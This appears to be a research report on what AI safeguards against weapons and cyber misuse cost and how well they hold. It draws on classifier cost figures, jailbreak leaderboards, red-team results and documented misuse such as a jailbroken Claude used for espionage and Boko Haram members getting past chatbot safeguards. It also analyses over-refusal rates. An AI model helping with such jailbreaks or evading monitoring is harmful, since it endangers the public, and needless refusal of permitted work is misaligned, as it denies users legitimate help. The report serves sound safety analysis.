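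The word "uncensored" covers very different products. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. Someone who downloads it to read about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings wants fewer political restrictions and may have no interest in weapons. Other users of uncensored models want erotica, violent fiction or security research, and a small number want help with a crime. Download counts combine all these groups, along with automated downloads and people who try a model once.

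Downloads are an even worse measure of lost revenue, because the models are usually free and many of their users would never have paid for a commercial one. Axios describes demand for erotic AI content as booming but difficult to track. Still, Kireyev and Vitorino's work suggests that open models can compete for requests that commercial ones refuse.

This competition gives a commercial developer a reason to relax its rules on erotica or dark fiction, which could win back ordinary users. It has much less reason to weaken its protection against biological weapons, since few paying customers want that help. A developer that responds only to demand might therefore allow more adult content while leaving its CBRN safeguards as they are. It would gain nothing from strengthening them, because people who choose an uncensored model for its fiction do not care how well a commercial model resists a weapons-related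 jailbreak.

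## What strong safeguards cost to build and run

A developer wins few customers by strengthening its protection against weapons requests, but it may do so anyway if the burden is small. Stronger protection requires computing power for the extra checks and staff to build and repair the system. It also delays users and blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic has published figures on computing use and refusals for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

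### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version of its classifiers. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for each category on the company's list of permitted and prohibited uses, called a constitution. Software then translated, reworded and disguised them so that the classifiers would learn to recognize the same content in unfamiliar forms. The permitted examples teach the classifiers what not to block, which limits over-refusal.

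Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's request. The other checks the model's answer as it is generated, estimating after each word or word fragment how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops. Users can therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for the full answer to be checked.

Anthropic built the first prototype for robustness above all else and invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

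Anthropic then built a cheaper version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. The reported fall in jailbreak success from 86% to under 5% comes from automated tests of this version with attacks about chemical weapons. The new version refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 (0.38%) and added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model.

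These favorable figures come from a different system than the one that withstood thousands of hours of human attack. The system they describe covered only chemical weapons, and no paid red-teamers had targeted it. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader CBRN constitution, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bounty program found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

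### How the cost fell

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks got past the older design because its two filters judged the request and the answer separately, and each looked harmless on its own. They replaced both filters with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but it cost 50% more to run.

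To save money, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the expensive one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computing cost because it ran on every conversation. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from numbers the main model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. In an example using Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

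Removing the small classifier cut the cost to 23% of its previous level. The probe also passed on 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which lowered the cost further to roughly 13%. This matches the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report for this step.

| System | Computing cost (two-filter design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
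| Two separate filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers found only one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in the final system after an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

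The reduction in computing is much better established than the other improvements. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the two-filter system that the same team rebuilt and measured, and the last step slightly increased them.

The evidence for greater robustness is also thin. If the final system were no better than the two-filter design, red-teamers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks in the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

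Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to serve traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computing, because the second classifier uses the same amount whichever model it protects.

### From false positives to lost revenue

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags by mistake. To see what these rates could mean for a business, suppose a developer earns $20,000 from every million requests, or 2 cents each, and spends $10,000 of that on computing. Suppose also that every blocked request is a false positive and leads an annoyed customer to take ten requests' worth of business elsewhere. Each block then costs the developer 20 cents.

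| Classifiers | Blocked per million | Lost revenue | Extra computing | Total, as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (0.38% blocked, 23.7% more computing) | 3,800 | $760 | $2,370 | 16% |
| 2026 (0.05% blocked, 1% more computing) | 500 | $100 | $100 | 1% |

On these assumptions, the older classifiers cost more in computing than in lost customers. The figure of ten lost requests per block is a guess, because user studies have measured abandoned conversations, not canceled accounts. If each block led to a hundred lost requests instead, the 2026 classifiers would lose the developer $1,000, or 5% of revenue, and refusals would cost far more than computing.

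Even when the average block rate is low, a few customers can receive most of the blocks. If biologists and security professionals sent 1% of the requests but received all 500 blocks, one in twenty of their requests would fail. Limits that affect little traffic can also cause trouble for the developer. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its limits on using Claude Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic initially hid these limits from users, then apologized and changed them.

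### Cyber and biology safeguards

The published rates of 0.38% and 0.05% come from classifiers for weapons topics. Cyber safeguards are harder to keep from affecting ordinary customers, because software companies protect their systems using many of the same techniques that attackers use to break into them.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories and intends to block everything in the two most dangerous. One covers activities such as making ransomware, which few legitimate customers need, but the other includes penetration testing, where companies hire people to break into their own systems, which is part of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a safety margin. It intends to allow debugging and fixing known flaws. However, after the export controls it retrained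 its classifier, and the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, which affected programmers who do no security work.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities as long as it doesn't develop ways to exploit them. The figure therefore overstates how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

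OpenAI also uses a two-stage check. Its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a report on the model's safety, describes a fast classifier that detects cybersecurity topics and a second model that determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI expects the system to flag some valuable work, so it offers verified defenders a separate access program. For the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, it sent suspicious requests to a less capable model and expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

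The access programs recover some of the lost usefulness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue, a version for defenders, completed every test task in finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities, while the version with ordinary safeguards completed fewer. But verification takes staff time, and a small security firm may choose another supplier before it gets approval.

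Biology safeguards that block only weapons-related requests affect fewer customers, since few people need help with dangerous pathogens. But according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. People who wanted help understanding a lab result or a symptom were sent to a less capable model.

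In August 2026, two months after launch, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut these transfers by about 85% in its tests. Most everyday health and education questions now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. This makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Few customers do this work, but a drug company could spend far more than an ordinary subscriber.

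Astra shows a milder version of the same trade-off. On OpenAI's biology tests, which measure the model without its outer classifiers, the safety score for requests with both harmless and harmful uses rose from 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.970 for Astra. The refusal rate for harmless biology requests doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. The rate was 8.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5, so OpenAI has still made large gains on both measures over two generations. The test prompts are not a sample of ordinary traffic, so customers would see different rates.

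Cyber safeguards probably cost developers more overall than biology safeguards. Anthropic could return most everyday biology questions to Fable 5 by describing harmless uses in more detail. This helps less with cyber requests, where the developer often has to find out who the customer is or turn away legitimate business.

### Costs outside the percentages

Developing a classifier takes staff time in addition to the computing overhead of running it. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. OpenAI describes the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.4 as the result of months of intensive work across the company. Retraining Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks, including consultations with experts inside and outside Anthropic. Safeguards also need maintenance once they are built,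 and Anthropic is creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Salaries for this work are largely a fixed cost, so the cost per user is lower for a developer with a billion users than for one with a million. Publishing the methods helps smaller competitors, though Anthropic withheld some details to avoid helping attackers.

Strong safeguards can also delay a launch. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It launched with a crude one instead, which avoided the delay but produced many false positives. OpenAI presumably lost some sales by limiting access to Astra's most advanced cyber features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned that safeguards on the broadly available version might flag legitimate activity.

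Monitoring reduces privacy because a developer has to keep conversations to search them for misuse. Some business customers insist that it keep nothing. Anthropic plans to store the data for its checks in cloud systems that the customer controls. Until that option is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which presumably leaves Anthropic less able to detect slow or repeated attacks from those accounts. If so, customers' demand for privacy has temporarily weakened a safeguard that the public can't see.

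The 1% figure also excludes the cost of every other safeguard layer. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs that the model is acting without authorization, which it says has a "significant compute cost". This monitoring targets the model's own misbehavior more than jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for it out of the same revenue as its jailbreak safeguards.

### Whether cheaper safeguards change the incentive

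Sharma and colleagues presented the 2025 costs as low enough for a commercial product, but a year later Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the same costs had limited the system's use. Commercial pressure evidently worked against robust safeguards at those costs, and it gave Anthropic a reason to look for cheaper ones.

If the hypothetical developer from the economic analysis earns $20 billion a year, the 2025 classifiers would cost it about $3.1 billion annually and the 2026 classifiers $200 million. When attribution is unlikely, its expected loss from catastrophic misuse is only $10 million a year, so neither system would pay for itself. If attribution is certain and a catastrophe would cost the company $50 billion, the expected loss rises to $500 million a year. The 2025 classifiers would still cost more than they could save, but the 2026 ones would be worth buying if they removed more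 than 40% of the risk.

The claim that markets penalize robustness is therefore much weaker for narrow CBRN classifiers than it was in early 2025. These classifiers cost about 1% of revenue, so a large developer can run them out of caution or conviction without losing much ground to competitors, even if customers never pay extra for the protection. The claim remains strong for the broad cyber and biology blocks on the most capable models, because most of their cost comes from turning away legitimate work, which cheaper computing does not reduce.

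## How well companies and harm categories withstand attack tests

If strong safeguards against weapons requests cost only about 1% of revenue, every leading developer could afford them. Yet attack tests show very large differences in robustness between companies, and between kinds of harm for a single company's model.

### Four models and 1,500 attacks

For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, FAR.AI attacked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI combined publicly known jailbreak methods into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

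FAR.AI tested attacks in three rounds to save money. It first tried every attack on eight harmful requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
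|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

On the two weaker models, expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks much more often than random attacks were. The rates were 77% for expert-guided attacks and 6.3% for random ones on Grok 4.5, and 46% and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

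The cost estimates come from the random search and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a jailbreak for Grok's cyber domain alone cost about $24. The $14,200 figure is a statistical minimum because FAR.AI found no jailbreak in either of the stronger models, though some may exist. If 0.3% of all such random attacks worked on Fable 5, a sample of 1,000 would include no successful attacks about 5% of the time.

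When FAR.AI sent the chemistry and explosives requests without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of them. A casual user asking about those subjects would see all four models almost always refuse, and could not tell that a low-effort, ready-made attack would get past the safeguards on Gemini and Grok. In these two domains, those safeguards fit the description of reputation-adequate.

### How far to trust the ranking

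An AI system scored the answers, and FAR.AI checked it against 600 answers its staff had labeled. The system wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high. The error rates were similar for Grok and Gemini, the two models with many successes to check.

FAR.AI did not test whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety. He also said that Google tests its models extensively and protects them in several layers. Some of the 249 jailbreaks might indeed yield little that a weapon maker could use, but differences in severity don't explain why Claude and GPT withstood the same attacks on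 the same requests.

FAR.AI also works with some of the companies it ranks. It red-teamed GPT-5, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI and Google fixed problems FAR.AI had disclosed to them. According to *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026), FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, previously worked at Google DeepMind. There is no sign that these ties biased the scoring, but a developer that has already fixed weaknesses FAR.AI knows how to find has an advantage in its next test. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result may therefore overstate how well it would do against a different team.

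FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the tested attacks reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. To meet the standard, FAR.AI recommends independent filters on requests and answers, along with monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals.

FAR.AI attributes the better defenses to more than a year of work, starting with Anthropic's deployment of Constitutional Classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered safeguards for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Google and xAI may be behind partly because they started later, although that would also have been their choice. xAI may since have improved. The security vendor F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models, but it uses different attacks and scoring, so this rank can't be compared directly with Grok's place in FAR.AI's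 test.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Other testers have also found that companies look alike until someone attacks their models. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. All four scored above 0.9 on a set of simple harmful prompts. On HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark, their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98.

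*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared how well 15 closed models withstood 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 persistent attacks, in which the attacker keeps adapting over several messages. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. The table gives their results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro below the benchmark scores.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
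|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple harmful prompts (higher is safer) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench (higher is safer) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Single prompts that succeeded | 2.7% | 2.2% | 18.1% | – |
| Persistent attacks that succeeded | 24.7% | 11.2% | 73.4% | – |

xAI had two entries in Cisco's test, because Conley and Chang ran Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Without reasoning, persistent attacks succeeded over 54 percentage points more often than single prompts did.

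Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Persistent attacks on Nova Lite had a success rate almost 35 percentage points lower than single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest success rate for persistent attacks of any model tested, at 7.9%. A company that does poorly on single-prompt tests is therefore not always weak against persistent attacks. Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add, so these figures reflect the models' refusal training better than a product's full defenses.

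Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, found that five language models all did much worse under established jailbreak attacks than on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 54%, Gemini 3 Pro from 88% to 41%, and Grok 4.1 Fast from 67% to 46%. Gemini would therefore have seemed far safer than Grok in ordinary use, though it was slightly easier to break. FAR.AI tested later versions and found Grok easier to break, so the ranking of Google and xAI depends on the version and the test. GPT-5.2 withstood the jailbreak attacks better than Gemini or Grok, and OpenAI and Anthropic also did better than Google and xAI on HarmBench and in FAR.AI's test.

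Davies found only a weak link between capability and robustness, and tests of whether reasoning helps have produced conflicting results. *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a joint study by Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford that challenged the belief that better reasoning makes models safer. In Cisco's test, however, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success of persistent attacks by 45 points, and FAR.AI also says more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. A deployer might turn reasoning off to get faster or cheaper answers without knowing how much protection it gives up.

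### What experts can still break

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. But the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks and took measures against them.

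The two testers also got different results for the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI again found no universal jailbreak, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. FAR.AI required a universal jailbreak to work on only three quarters of requests, so a looser definition can't explain the institute's success.

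The main reason is that the two organizations tested against different attackers. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and left out methods that adapt to the model being tested, which it considers especially effective against well-defended systems but too expensive for a broad comparison. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute look for new attacks full time. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and FAR.AI's report lists it among the methods it excluded. A model that stops all 1,500 prepared attacks can therefore still fail against a specialist who works on it for a day.

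Timing may also matter, because the institute attacked GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, while FAR.AI tested the released version, after OpenAI had responded to the institute's findings. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked, so nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the update would stop the institute's experts.

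OpenAI argues in the GPT-5.6 system card that one successful jailbreak is not enough for severe harm, because an attacker has to complete a chain of steps with safeguards throughout. It reserves the most sensitive cyber and biology capabilities for trusted defenders. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

The argument about the chain is reasonable for an attacker who gets one answer and is then refused. It is weaker for the institute's jailbreaks, which lasted through long cyber tasks. Restricted access helps only if a jailbreak of the public version can't unlock the same abilities. Monitoring and account bans could still stop a real attacker. The institute's testers work with the developers' cooperation, so they presumably don't have to worry about bans. The hours they spent therefore probably underestimate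 the effort a criminal of equal skill would need.

The institute's results also limit what the best-performing companies can claim. Davies's team broke every model it tried. He reported in December 2025 that this took between about 30 minutes and five hours, depending on the provider, though he called time a rough measure. His team had also found that attackers responded to each improvement in defense by developing more sophisticated methods, and he thought developers were far from stopping dedicated attackers.

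Such evidence may become harder to get. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the two companies will not give the institute access to their new models. Outsiders could still run tests like FAR.AI's on released products, but both companies already pass those tests.

### Biology, cyber and other harms

Davies found a larger gap between harm categories than between providers. The most resistant provider's model took about ten times as long to break as the least resistant one. Within a single model, safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to break, about 30 times as long as the ten minutes for other harmful content. He attributes this difference to dedicated investment in guarding against a narrow set of requests.

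Even xAI seems to have given biology some priority. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. If xAI had made the model more cautious in general, those domains should have improved too.

The zero for biology may be too low, because the scoring system missed 33% of real biology successes, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would get credit for only about 48, fewer than the roughly 54 needed to count as universal. But FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 with the same system, so the miss rate must vary between attacks. The comparison between the two versions is therefore more trustworthy than the comparison between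 biology and cyber.

Grok's safeguards took the least effort to break in cyber, and the institute's recent successes against OpenAI's models also involved cyber requests. This fits the fact that developers lose more legitimate business from cyber safeguards than from biology safeguards. A developer that wanted to protect people from catastrophe without losing much revenue would strengthen its biology safeguards first. But the institute has not published matching biology times for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's cyber defenses are weaker than its biology defenses or are only attacked more.

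### Whether embarrassing harms get the best protection

Attack tests mostly contradict the prediction that a developer concerned only with its reputation would make the content most likely to cause a scandal the hardest to obtain. Such content includes hate speech, sexual images and anything that endangers children.

In Cisco's test, single prompts succeeded most often when they sought hate speech, profanity or specialized advice. Some of these successes may reflect lenient rules more than weak safeguards, since a developer may choose to allow profanity. Lenient rules are a less convincing explanation for graphic images. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard used a relatively simple jailbreak to get graphic sexual and violent images from both ChatGPT and Grok. They published the Grok result in July, six months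 after the scandal over Grok's images of real people. xAI had restricted edits to real people's photos, but the jailbreak could still produce other, similar images.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed one test even without a jailbreak. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, including ones related to radicalization and child sexual abuse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

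Google had improved Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test after FAR.AI told it about the problem, but the improvement did not carry over to the next model. A company that treated such content as a serious threat to its reputation would presumably have checked for it again before release. Alternatively, Google may have thought that few people would discover the problem, since the test relied on instructions that an ordinary user would not give.

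Differences between products provide evidence that reputation does shape safeguards. People can use the same company's models through a website or through an API, which lets developers' own software send requests to the model. Most screenshots that the public shares come from websites, so a company worried about embarrassment might moderate its website more strictly.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how much Gemini and ChatGPT moderated answers on their websites and through their APIs. In October 2025, they submitted 100 sensitive statements both ways, covering religion, politics, sexuality, hate and subjects such as violence and crime. Two of the researchers judged together which answer was more moderated, meaning more filtered or cautious, and two AI models made separate judgments.

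| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three found the websites stricter more often, but the evidence only weakly supports Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that the difference is systematic. The human raters judged the website stricter in nine cases and the API in five, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time if there were no real difference. Only Claude Haiku's ratings showed a large gap, and its judgments about moderation matched the humans' in just 45% of cases for Gemini and 14% for ChatGPT. A separate classifier rated 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, against 26% of its API answers, but for Gemini it rated more API answers as moderated (89%)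 than website answers (78%).

The differences by subject only partly fit a concern for reputation. According to GPT-4o, Gemini's website was seven times as likely as the API to be the stricter of the two on sexuality, and twice as likely on politics. There was no difference on hate speech, and the API was stricter on violence, drugs and crime. Each category had only 20 statements, so a few answers could change these ratios. Companies also have reasons besides reputation to be careful on their websites. Children and other members of the public use the websites directly, while businesses that use an API often add their own filters.

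The study measured caution toward plainly worded statements and did not include jailbreaks. A company can be strict with ordinary users on subjects that could embarrass it and still have weak defenses against jailbreaks on those subjects, because making a model refuse direct requests is much easier than making it resist an attacker. This would explain how models can refuse nearly all simple harmful prompts even though attackers can break their defenses against most kinds of harmful content within minutes.

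Concern for reputation could also motivate strong biology safeguards, since a news story about a chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon would embarrass its developer more than any offensive image. But a developer worried only about such stories could stop once its safeguards withstood a journalist who spent an afternoon trying a few published jailbreaks. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI exceed that standard, since they withstood all 500 attacks from an experienced red-teamer, whereas Gemini and Grok did not. Attack tests can't explain why these companies made different choices, because they measure only the strength of a defense.

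## Records of real misuse and how little of it reaches the market

Attack tests measure how easily someone could misuse a model, but customers and investors can respond only to misuse they hear about. Before real misuse costs a developer revenue, someone has to detect it, trace it to a model and make it public. Buyers then have to care enough to change what they do. The chance of attribution in the developer's calculation depends on the first three steps. If each had an independent 50% chance of happening, one case in eight would be publicly traced to a model.

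### A campaign that Anthropic found

In November 2025, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of the company's models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it calls GTG-1002. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to the memo.

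The attackers had jailbroken Claude, so its refusal training failed, but a slower layer of defense worked. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated. It banned the accounts, notified the affected organizations, shared its findings with governments and other companies, and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

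A hacked organization can find traces of the intruder on its own network but can't see the prompts behind the attack. Anthropic could see them, so the public's knowledge of Claude's role depended largely on whether Anthropic was willing to publish.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic lost any business because of the news. The company was privately held, so it had no public share price to fall, and a customer who quietly chose another supplier would have left no public record. Anthropic also warned that attackers could exploit other models with similar abilities in the same way. Customers who believed this had little reason to switch.

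### Misuse that outsiders found

Antonia Juelich, a field researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency in Nigeria, and learned how the group uses chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both factions have dedicated AI units, and the Islamic State trained Boko Haram commanders to get past safeguards. Members used chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful explosives.

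ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". She told AFP that terrorist groups had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers had thought, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

Interviews are good evidence that the group used chatbots and wanted more from them, but weaker evidence of uplift, since a former member may not know whether the group could have built the same device from a manual.

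The Decoder lists six products that the group used: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. ADF Magazine mentions only ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, while OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, mentions only ChatGPT and Gemini. Readers may therefore blame different companies depending on which summary they saw. A customer who wanted to avoid every company on the full list would have to give up most of the leading chatbots, and blame shared by six competitors gives none of them much of an advantage over the others.

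According to the German broadcaster DW, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that counters online threats, saw extremists sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Until OpenAI detects these users, their misuse adds a trivial amount to its revenue.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but do not name the model, the victims or whoever detected the activity. A buyer therefore could not use this information to choose between developers.

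### Why published cases are a poor guide

A developer's own misuse reports cover only cases that it detected and chose to publish. A customer who counts those cases may end up avoiding the developer that looks hardest for misuse, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Developer | Cases of misuse in a year | Cases it detects | Cases it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
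| Careless | 5,000 | 250 | 5 |

The careless developer has five times as much misuse but publishes a tenth as many cases.

Anthropic has continued to publish reports on misuse. A catalog of security research lists 37 group labels for *Countering misuse of AI*, released in September 2026. The number partly reflects how much Anthropic investigates, so we can't tell from it whether criminals use Claude more than other models, or whether Claude's safeguards have weakened since GTG-1002. Developers of open-weight models have even less to report, because they receive no record of what people do with a downloaded copy.

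Developers can also ignore what outsiders tell them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and attached evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A developer that doesn't follow up on such reports will have fewer problems to disclose, and its customers may take the lack of disclosures as a sign that its safeguards work.

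### Incidents and company filings

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors in their filings about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares. If misuse regularly cost companies money, it should appear in these filings.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of the incidents. A language model sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of each. The researchers then checked whether a company had warned of the relevant type of risk before an incident and whether it did so in its next filing. They could check both for 1,901 incidents.

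In 950 of these cases, or 50%, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. In another 845 it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 it added the disclosure afterward. In the remaining seven, it dropped the disclosure afterward for unrelated reasons, such as the settlement of a lawsuit.

The share that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but their own incidents explain little of this improvement. Companies began disclosing a new type of AI risk 972 times, and only 6% of these disclosures came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the new warnings came after the release of ChatGPT, when companies began to write about AI risks in general.

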